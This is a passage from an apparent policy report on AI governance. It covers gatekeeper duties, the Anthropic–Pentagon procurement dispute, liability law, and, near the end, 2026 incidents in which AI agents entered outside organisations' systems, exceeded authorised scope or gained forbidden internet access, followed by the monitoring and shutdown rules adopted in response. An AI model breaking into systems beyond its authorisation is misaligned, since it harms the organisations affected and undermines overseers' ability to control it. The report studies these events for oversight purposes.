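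WhatsApp offers a more direct test. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed the terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from January 2026, while keeping its own assistant in the app. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change while it investigated. Meta later said it would allow rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee.

Competition law also makes joint restraint risky. Suppose the main cloud companies agreed to stop selling computing power to firms that had closed their training schemes. The agreement might reduce cumulative dependence, but a court could treat it as an illegal boycott. Users have already brought a proposed class action accusing the leading AI platforms of unlawful collaboration. In November 2026, a judge refused to separate xAI's corporate successor, SpaceXAI, from that case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI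 Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### Whether gatekeepers should have public duties

One proposal is to treat gatekeepers somewhat like railways and telephone companies, which had to serve everyone on published terms. Gatekeepers would have to give reasons before refusing an agent, allow an independent appeal, and apply the same rules to their own agents. Muse and Cursor show why a developer might want this. The public might benefit too. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, told the appeals court that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that, like Perplexity's agent, often work through accounts users have agreed to share. If a platform could treat all such tools as hacking, it could shut out the people who investigate it.

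Website owners can reasonably answer that they are responsible for their customers' accounts, and that a duty to admit every agent would expose them to badly built ones. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, wrote that server operators need legal power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they should. Letting owners refuse agents for stated security reasons, with an outside body checking those reasons, would deal with much of this disagreement.

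However, open access does not limit cumulative dependence on AI and probably increases it. If every shop had to admit every agent, people would hand over more of their shopping. A duty to limit delegation would counter this, but it would leave companies such as Apple and Visa to decide how much work a society should give to AI. These companies are unelected, and most of them sell AI or earn money when agents do more. Amazon could also have presented its block on Muse as a measure against dependence while promoting its own assistant, Rufus.

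As with large employers, a duty to report would have fewer drawbacks. Without naming customers, card networks could give statistical offices yearly totals of purchases by registered agents, and cloud companies could report how much computing power each industry uses for AI. Combined with employers' reports on trainees, these totals could show where delegation is growing while training shrinks.

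## What purchasing disputes show about governments as buyers

A government could pass a law requiring cloud companies to report how much computing power each industry uses for AI. It could also make these reports a condition of its own cloud contracts, without a vote in the legislature. Governments buy AI for their own work too, so their purchases help determine how much public services depend on it.

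### The buyer's instruments

Purchasing rules set what officials may buy and what they must check first. Standard clauses are terms that officials put into every contract of a certain kind, and a supplier that refuses them usually loses the sale. Approved-supplier lists save each office from vetting the same company again. The American programme FedRAMP, for example, checks the security of cloud services on behalf of federal agencies. Exclusion bars a supplier and can also stop other contractors from using its products in their government work.

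A health ministry that bought scan-reading software for its forty hospitals could require the software to hide its reading until the doctor had recorded her own, and could drop any company that later removed the feature. A clause requiring the hospitals to train enough radiologists would be much weaker, because the hospitals do the hiring and no software company would sue a customer for training too few. The ministry would have to impose that condition through the hospitals' budgets.

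### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested.

Anthropic's relations with the US government were good at first. The company passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and in June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP's highest authorisation. In July the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government for 1 dollar.

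The department's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems.

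In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but insisted on the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. Both prohibitions limited how much judgement the state could hand to a machine, and the department wanted to remove that limit. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every departmental contract for AI services. Developers publish their own rules for their models, but a standard clause like this can override the usage limits of every developer that wants the department's business.

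### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either dangerous or indispensable.

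Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump accused the company of trying to strong-arm the department and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that relied on it, such as the Department of Defense, six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

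Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. It rested on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had written one business day after Hegseth's announcement. In it, Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

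Some agencies cut off Claude within hours. The following Monday, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency with an exit plan would already have done. Contractors also learned how much they relied on one model only when a buyer threatened to take it away. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and trade associations told the court that their members might have to re-engineer products that contained work done with Claude.

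### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two laws differ.

| | Section 3252, a defence statute | Section 4713, a general procurement statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
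| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | The department may exclude Anthropic, which has asked for a rehearing |

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The department had first claimed the company might switch Claude off during an operation. When the evidence showed it could not, the department argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version. But the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the government conceded that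 Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin's ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in September the majority found "ample support" for the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that Anthropic's motives do not matter under this statute.

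The two courts differed less in their views of the technology than in their rulings. Anthropic cannot intervene in a deployed model, but any refusals it trained into the model remain. The courts did interpret some events differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also considered. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about a model built for the military.

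Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that the second statute also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s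 Case Next?*).

Anthropic's warning about the reach of the ruling has some merit, since every large developer trains its models to refuse certain tasks. If a developer trained its model to wait for a person's approval before any irreversible action, and the department wanted it to act alone, that safeguard might count as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading, even though the developer had disclosed it. The ruling lets the department decide whether to treat it as one, so developers that want military work have a reason to train fewer such limits into their models.

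### Who should set the limits

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates operational uncertainty. He could add that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Michael made a more practical objection on CNBC on 20 November, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He asked how the department could use software whose terms rule out weapons development when its suppliers make weapons. The restriction he described is wider than the two prohibitions in the court record.

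Anthropic answered that it knew its model's failures better than the customer did. That is a good reason for a supplier to decline a use, and the law allowed the department to buy elsewhere if it disagreed. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The harder problem is that Congress had not settled either disputed use in terms that satisfied both sides. Without such a law, contract negotiations determine what the military may delegate, and the next supplier may ask for weaker limits.

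### What the rules ask of agencies

Two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 set the main rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. In the purchasing memorandum, the office tells agencies to guard against supplier lock-in through terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. The other memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, operator training and human oversight. Agencies must stop high-impact uses that do not meet these practices. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so the rules did not apply to the military uses in dispute.

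Later federal contract terms deal more with what a supplier's model may refuse or favour. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to require "ideological neutrality" in contracts for language models. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause under which suppliers would license their AI for any lawful government purpose, which is close to what Hegseth had demanded.

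The European Union's model clauses of March 2025 are voluntary terms for buying AI, and a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission maintains them. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier promises much of what the AI Act requires of providers, so a city can ask for these commitments before the Act's high-risk duties apply. The clauses leave payment, delivery and liability to the main contract, where a buyer should also put any exit plan it wants.

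Exit plans are common in other public contracts. The British government's standard contract for large services requires the supplier to plan early for handing the work over to the government or another company. British employment law also helps with the handover because the employees who do the work usually transfer to the new contractor, but it can't help in this way if software has been doing the work.

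The main weakness of all these documents as protection against cumulative dependence is that they address the supplier's hold on the buyer but don't require the buyer to keep the ability to do the work itself. The American rules also encourage competition, but they don't cap the share of an agency's work that one model may do. The staff training the documents call for, like the AI Act's literacy duty, covers only how to use and oversee AI. An agency could also meet the rules on lock-in, as a bank can meet the rules on exit plans, without keeping anyone who can do the work by hand.

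The budget office could close this gap without a statute. It could require each agency to do a sample of its high-impact work without AI every year and report how long the work took and how many errors staff made. The armed forces already practice operating without satellite navigation for similar reasons. Agencies that buy AI to save staff time are unlikely to volunteer, because the tests would use up some of that time.

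Foreign purchases also raise the question of whether a government can leave its supplier. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal worth about 300 million dollars for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* quotes the defence minister's assurance that the servers and data will stay with the Polish armed forces. The newsletter asks what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year, which the assurance does not address. France announced in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier. Poland may not have a similar option, since its minister said that no European company could offer the same capabilities.

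### How far a buyer's money reaches

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That excludes sales to other agencies and to contractors who use Claude in government work, but the agreement was small enough that the threat of losing it alone was unlikely to change the company's position.

A government can affect much more of a supplier's revenue by excluding it than through its own spending. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. A loss of 3 billion dollars would be 4.4% of the same annual revenue, or thirty times the value of the agreement. The company had an interest in a high estimate, and made it when its revenue was smaller. Lin's ruling removed the broadest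 part of the threat, Hegseth's attempt to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Investors were evidently not deterred, as Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars in its November listing, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Some suppliers have less room than Anthropic to refuse a government's terms. Palantir earned about 55% of its 2024 revenue from governments, so a large public buyer could probably get it to accept terms that Anthropic rejected. Public buyers therefore have the most bargaining power over specialised companies that sell mostly to the state, and less over the developers of the general models that many of those companies build on.

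The government's own need for AI also limits its power as a buyer. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, and Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. In the November interview Michael said Claude was no longer used for "war activities", but he did not say the department had stopped using it altogether.

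Changing supplier took the department only months because OpenAI and others were ready to take over the work. The ban did not require soldiers or analysts to do that work themselves, so it does not show how long they would need to take it over if every supplier became unavailable at once.

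## What court rulings and liability laws can reach

Few customers can bargain with an AI supplier as the Pentagon did. Most accept the supplier's standard terms and find out who bears a loss only when somebody sues. A court can then order a developer or deployer to pay, but only if the claimant has suffered an injury that the law recognises and that the defendant caused.

### Negligence, defective products and legal agents

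In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable person or company would have done (breach), that this failure caused the harm (causation), and that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. Suppose a hospital ignores a safety notice about its scan-reading software, which then misses a patient's tumour. The hospital owes its patients a duty of care, ignoring the notice was a breach, the corrected software would have found the tumour, and her illness is damage.

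Under strict product liability, a patient must show that the software was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. For design flaws, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to asking whether the maker took care. She may also have to show that the software is a product, because courts have traditionally treated services and ideas differently.

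Agency law determines who is legally responsible for an act. It defines an agent as a person or company that acts for another and under their control, which excludes software. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't escape liability by blaming its software, and the appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* reasoned similarly when it called a shopping assistant a tool. Nearly every American state also has a statute under which an electronic agent can commit its user to a contract that no person reviewed.

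### A deployer that blamed its chatbot

The best-known ruling against a deployer was over 650.88 Canadian dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But under the policy on another page of the site, customers could not get the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

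British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. Negligent misrepresentation is a form of negligence that concerns careless statements. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website.

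The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a deployer that submitted clear terms might do better. The ruling gives deployers a reason to check what their chatbots tell customers, but not to keep staff who could answer instead. A company can also respond by improving the chatbot, as Air Canada had told Moffatt it would.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

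Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in the federal district court for northern California.

Mobley's case against Workday depends on a phrase in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him continue with claims of disparate impact, the legal term for unintended discrimination. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that she described Workday's software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants nationwide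 to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintentional bias, and according to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts had agreed. Judge Lin rejected the argument, and in March the company asked to appeal the point before trial. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* interpreted Lin's order of 6 March as changing very little, although other articles had treated it as more significant.

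In June Lin denied most of another motion to dismiss. Claims under federal disability law and California's employment law went ahead, but one about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Applicants outside California could sue under the state's law because they alleged that Workday trained and ran the screening tools there, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. These rulings mean only that the allegations would support a claim if they were true. No court has found that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

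In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday said that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Control is a real difficulty for Mobley's theory, because a legal agent must be subject to its principal's control and an employer can't inspect the rules the software uses to reject people. Chang answers that the law requires only a right to control, even if the employer rarely uses it. The employer can end the contract, switch off features, audit the results or override a rejection. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the employer has kept formal authority while much of the real authority has moved to the vendor, and Title VII could apply to both companies. Chang would exclude a vendor that supplies only a database and does not score anyone.

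The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but Chang argues that this makes no difference because the word "agent" in the statute has its ordinary common-law meaning. Higher courts have not yet decided whether Chang is right. If so, applicants could sue the one company that can correct a biased ranking for thousands of employers at once.

The theory would still do little for trainees, because an employer that stops hiring juniors mainly disadvantages young people, and the federal age-discrimination law protects only people aged forty and over.

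### Developers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, in the federal district court for central Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial, so no appeals court reviewed the holding, and it set no binding precedent.

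*Garcia* shows that liability law can address dependence that injures an identifiable person. The complaint described a boy's attachment to a product and the design choices that encouraged it. When a region relies on scan-reading software, there is no identifiable victim until a patient is harmed.

A German court ruled in 2026 that Google is responsible for its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court had held that a search engine must act on unlawful content in its results only after someone has alerted it to a clear violation. That protection suits a company that lists other people's pages better than one whose model writes the answer. Like Air Canada, Google could reduce its legal risk by making the answers more accurate, and people might then rely on them more.

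### What supplier contracts do with the loss

Contracts determine how a developer and its business customers divide losses. Reworked, a publication on workplace technology, reports that every major AI provider disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, excludes liability for consequential losses, and typically limits damages to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), customers therefore usually bear the risk of an agent's actions, such as authorising a wrong payment, unless they have negotiated heavily. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest developers has updated its terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

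Suppose a hospital pays 50,000 euros a year for software that reads scans, and has to pay 2 million euros to a patient whose tumour the software missed. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, the hospital could recover at most 2.5% of that sum from the supplier. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract and can sue the developer directly.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, show how such clauses work together. Customers had to judge whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic promised to defend customers against copyright and patent claims but not injury claims. Customers had to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to their prompts, so a hospital might have had to pay for Anthropic's lawyers as well as its own. Anthropic's consumer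 terms make individual users responsible for the actions Claude takes for them.

These terms give the deployer a reason to be careful, and the deployer also decides how many people to train. But if the hospital expects to pay 200,000 euros a year for missed tumours and saves 240,000 by employing no juniors, it still gains 40,000 euros a year.

Agency law might undo part of this arrangement. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that a company running an AI agent that makes transactions for customers may be their legal agent and have to act in their best interests. A court would look at how the customer set up the AI agent and what terms she accepted, so the supplier's wording would matter here too.

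Suppliers can also use their terms to require oversight. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, sets requirements for uses with a higher risk of harming individuals, and the company can suspend customers who break them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the revision clarifies those requirements in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for physical actions that Claude takes autonomously. The previous version required a qualified professional to review certain advice before it reached a consumer. That rule creates work for such professionals but does not require anyone to train them.

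### What legislators have changed or proposed

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else shares the fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. They are also liable for their own faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. No contract can exclude this liability towards an injured person. But only individuals can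 claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used for work.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, such as a patient's claim against a careless hospital. In some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had influenced what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's law.

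In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Existing hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. The bill covers only hacking and was still a proposal in November.

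An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products nationwide, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. A House Democrat also circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Singapore has so far published a discussion paper, in May 2026, which does not change anyone's liability.

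### A claim for lost human skill

Suppose that in year eleven, the last senior radiologist in the region with forty hospitals has retired. A new type of scanner has made the software less accurate, and the software misses a patient's tumour. The table compares what the law would achieve in her claim and in one over the shortage of radiologists itself.

| What a claimant must show | The missed tumour | The shortage of radiologists |
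|---|---|---|
| Duty | The hospital owes its patients a duty of care | No hospital owes the region a duty to train its future radiologists |
| Breach | It used the software with nobody able to check it | It bought software that missed less than its juniors did, as every other hospital did |
| Causation | A competent reader would probably have seen the tumour | The region would still have run short if this hospital had kept its juniors |
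| Damage | Illness or death | Lost skill is neither an injury nor damage to property |
| Defect, in a product claim | The software missed what it should have found | The software worked, which is why hospitals stopped training |

The patient has a good claim against her hospital and perhaps one against the developer. Claims under the EU directive normally lapse ten years after the product was sold, unless the manufacturer has substantially modified it or the injury was slow to appear. If the hospital has used an unchanged copy since year one, she may be too late to claim under the directive. Even if she wins compensation, the region will still have no radiologists.

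She could try to include the lost skill in her own claim by arguing that the hospital was already negligent when it stopped training in year two. Common practice would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few other companies had fitted them. But a radio would have saved those barges, whereas anyone the hospital had trained might not have been there to read her scan.

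Over ten years the hospital's two seniors could have trained at most six radiologists. She could probably win if those six had stayed, but every other hospital would have been trying to hire them. If they had ended up at random among the forty hospitals, the chance of at least one working at hers would be about 14% (1 − (39/40)⁶), and a civil court usually requires more than 50%.

Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy sue its manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills. Each company's share of the damages would match its share of the market. By analogy, each hospital might pay a fortieth of the patient's loss. But the drug companies had all sold the same harmful product, and the patient would still need to show that each hospital had been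 at fault.

Other people also lose out, but their legal claims are even weaker. A graduate whom nobody trains has no right to a post, and negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. A radiologist whose skills fade would need to show that her employer owed her a duty to preserve them.

### Public nuisance and suits by states

Public nuisance law avoids some of these obstacles. It covers unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, so a state or city can sue without an injured individual, and a court can order defendants to pay to repair the harm. American states and cities used it against companies that made and sold opioids. In the radiology case, the repair could be a fund for training radiologists, which an award to a single patient would not create.

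The opioid cases also show how uncertain the theory is. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law did not extend to the marketing and sale of lawful products, which the company no longer controlled after selling them. Ohio's Supreme Court decided in 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred such claims. Opioid companies nevertheless agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion. A suit over the radiologists would be harder, because the hospitals acted lawfully and no court has recognised a public right to a supply of trained staff.

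States can also use consumer-protection law. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. According to Dickinson Wright, the attorney general wants the court to stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails" and from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair-competition laws.

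Among legal claims, deceptive advertising may come closest to addressing the loss of human skill. If a developer told hospitals that its software could safely replace trainees, while knowing that the hospitals would lose the ability to check it, a state could claim that the advertising was deceptive. But the easiest remedy for a court to order would be a warning, and hospitals that read it might still stop training people.

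### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove breach but would still have to show causation and recognised damage, and a claim for lost skill most clearly fails on those two elements. Strict liability would not help the hundred firms either, since their claims against one another cancel out. A statute could recognise a new kind of damage, but a developer would then have to pay for its customers' staffing decisions, which one expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey thought unfair.

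In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, up to 2 million euros for a death or injury, and requiring them to carry insurance. The Commission instead chose the fault-based proposal that it later withdrew. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a victim gets paid even if the operator is insolvent, as it does for car accidents.

Unlike a single hospital, an insurer would also have a reason to look at the total risk across hospitals. If it covered thirty of the forty hospitals and those thirty all relied on the same model, one faulty update could bring thirty sets of claims in a week. The insurer would want to know which customers share a supplier and whether anyone on their staff could still read scans. But insurers can refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, the standard policy forms used by many American insurers have included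 optional exclusions for generative AI.

### How the threat of liability changes defaults

Companies often change their products before a court makes them. In November 2025, while the *Garcia* case was still open, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Legislators and regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. Hawley predicts a similar effect from his bill. He told a Senate hearing that if developers knew they would be liable, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to training, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

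Fear of lawsuits could lead a developer to choose a worse default. It might bring back approval prompts as the default, because a recorded click lets it argue that the user agreed. In Anthropic's test, people caught few of the dangerous commands at such prompts, so the prompts might protect the developer in court better than they protect the user. Whether they did would depend largely on what judges accepted as a "reasonable safeguard" under a law like Hawley and Murphy's. If judges considered how often a safeguard works, Anthropic's published figures would be evidence against relying on prompts.

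Liability for errors also gives developers a reason to make their systems more accurate. A developer that has to pay for missed tumours will improve its scan reader, which helps patients but also makes hospitals more willing to stop training junior radiologists, increasing cumulative dependence.

Insurers could counter this by charging less to hospitals that can manage without the software for a week. The discount would have to be large to affect hiring. If three juniors cost a hospital 240,000 euros a year and its whole premium is 100,000, no discount would cover their cost, though a small one might pay for a monthly session in which the seniors read scans without the software.

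## What the 2026 agent incidents showed about who can stop a system

Courts and insurers mostly deal with harm that has already happened. In 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' systems without permission while developers were testing or training the agents, and somebody had to stop them. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), the incidents involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The fullest public record concerns OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

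### Who knew and who acted

| Event | Who knew first | When outsiders learned | Who could stop it | Who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests, from April | Anthropic | 30 July, with the European Commission told shortly before | Anthropic | Anthropic, which said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI's agents enter Australia's Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | OpenAI, or the portal's operators if they had known | Nobody, on the public record |
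| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face saw the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July (the intrusion) and 21 July (its source) | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI at the source | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, which announced a two-week training pause on 18 August and restarted its largest run on 28 August |
| An OpenAI research model gains internet access, 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | OpenAI | OpenAI, which paused frontier training until 1 October |
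| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope in internal tests | OpenAI | 28 September, from a press report | OpenAI | OpenAI, which shelved the October release |

Hugging Face blocked the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn that it was responsible until it asked Hugging Face to close off some access and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

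OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, security staff fixed the problems they had found and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the team's May observations were. Much like the uninformed manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, they had the formal authority to stop the tests but lacked the information to see why they should.

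OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

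OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it tested the monitoring on the same incident that had shown what to look for, which weakens the evidence. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. Another automated system would then decide whether to stop an AI system, as Anthropic's auto mode did for individual commands.

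### What the pauses stopped

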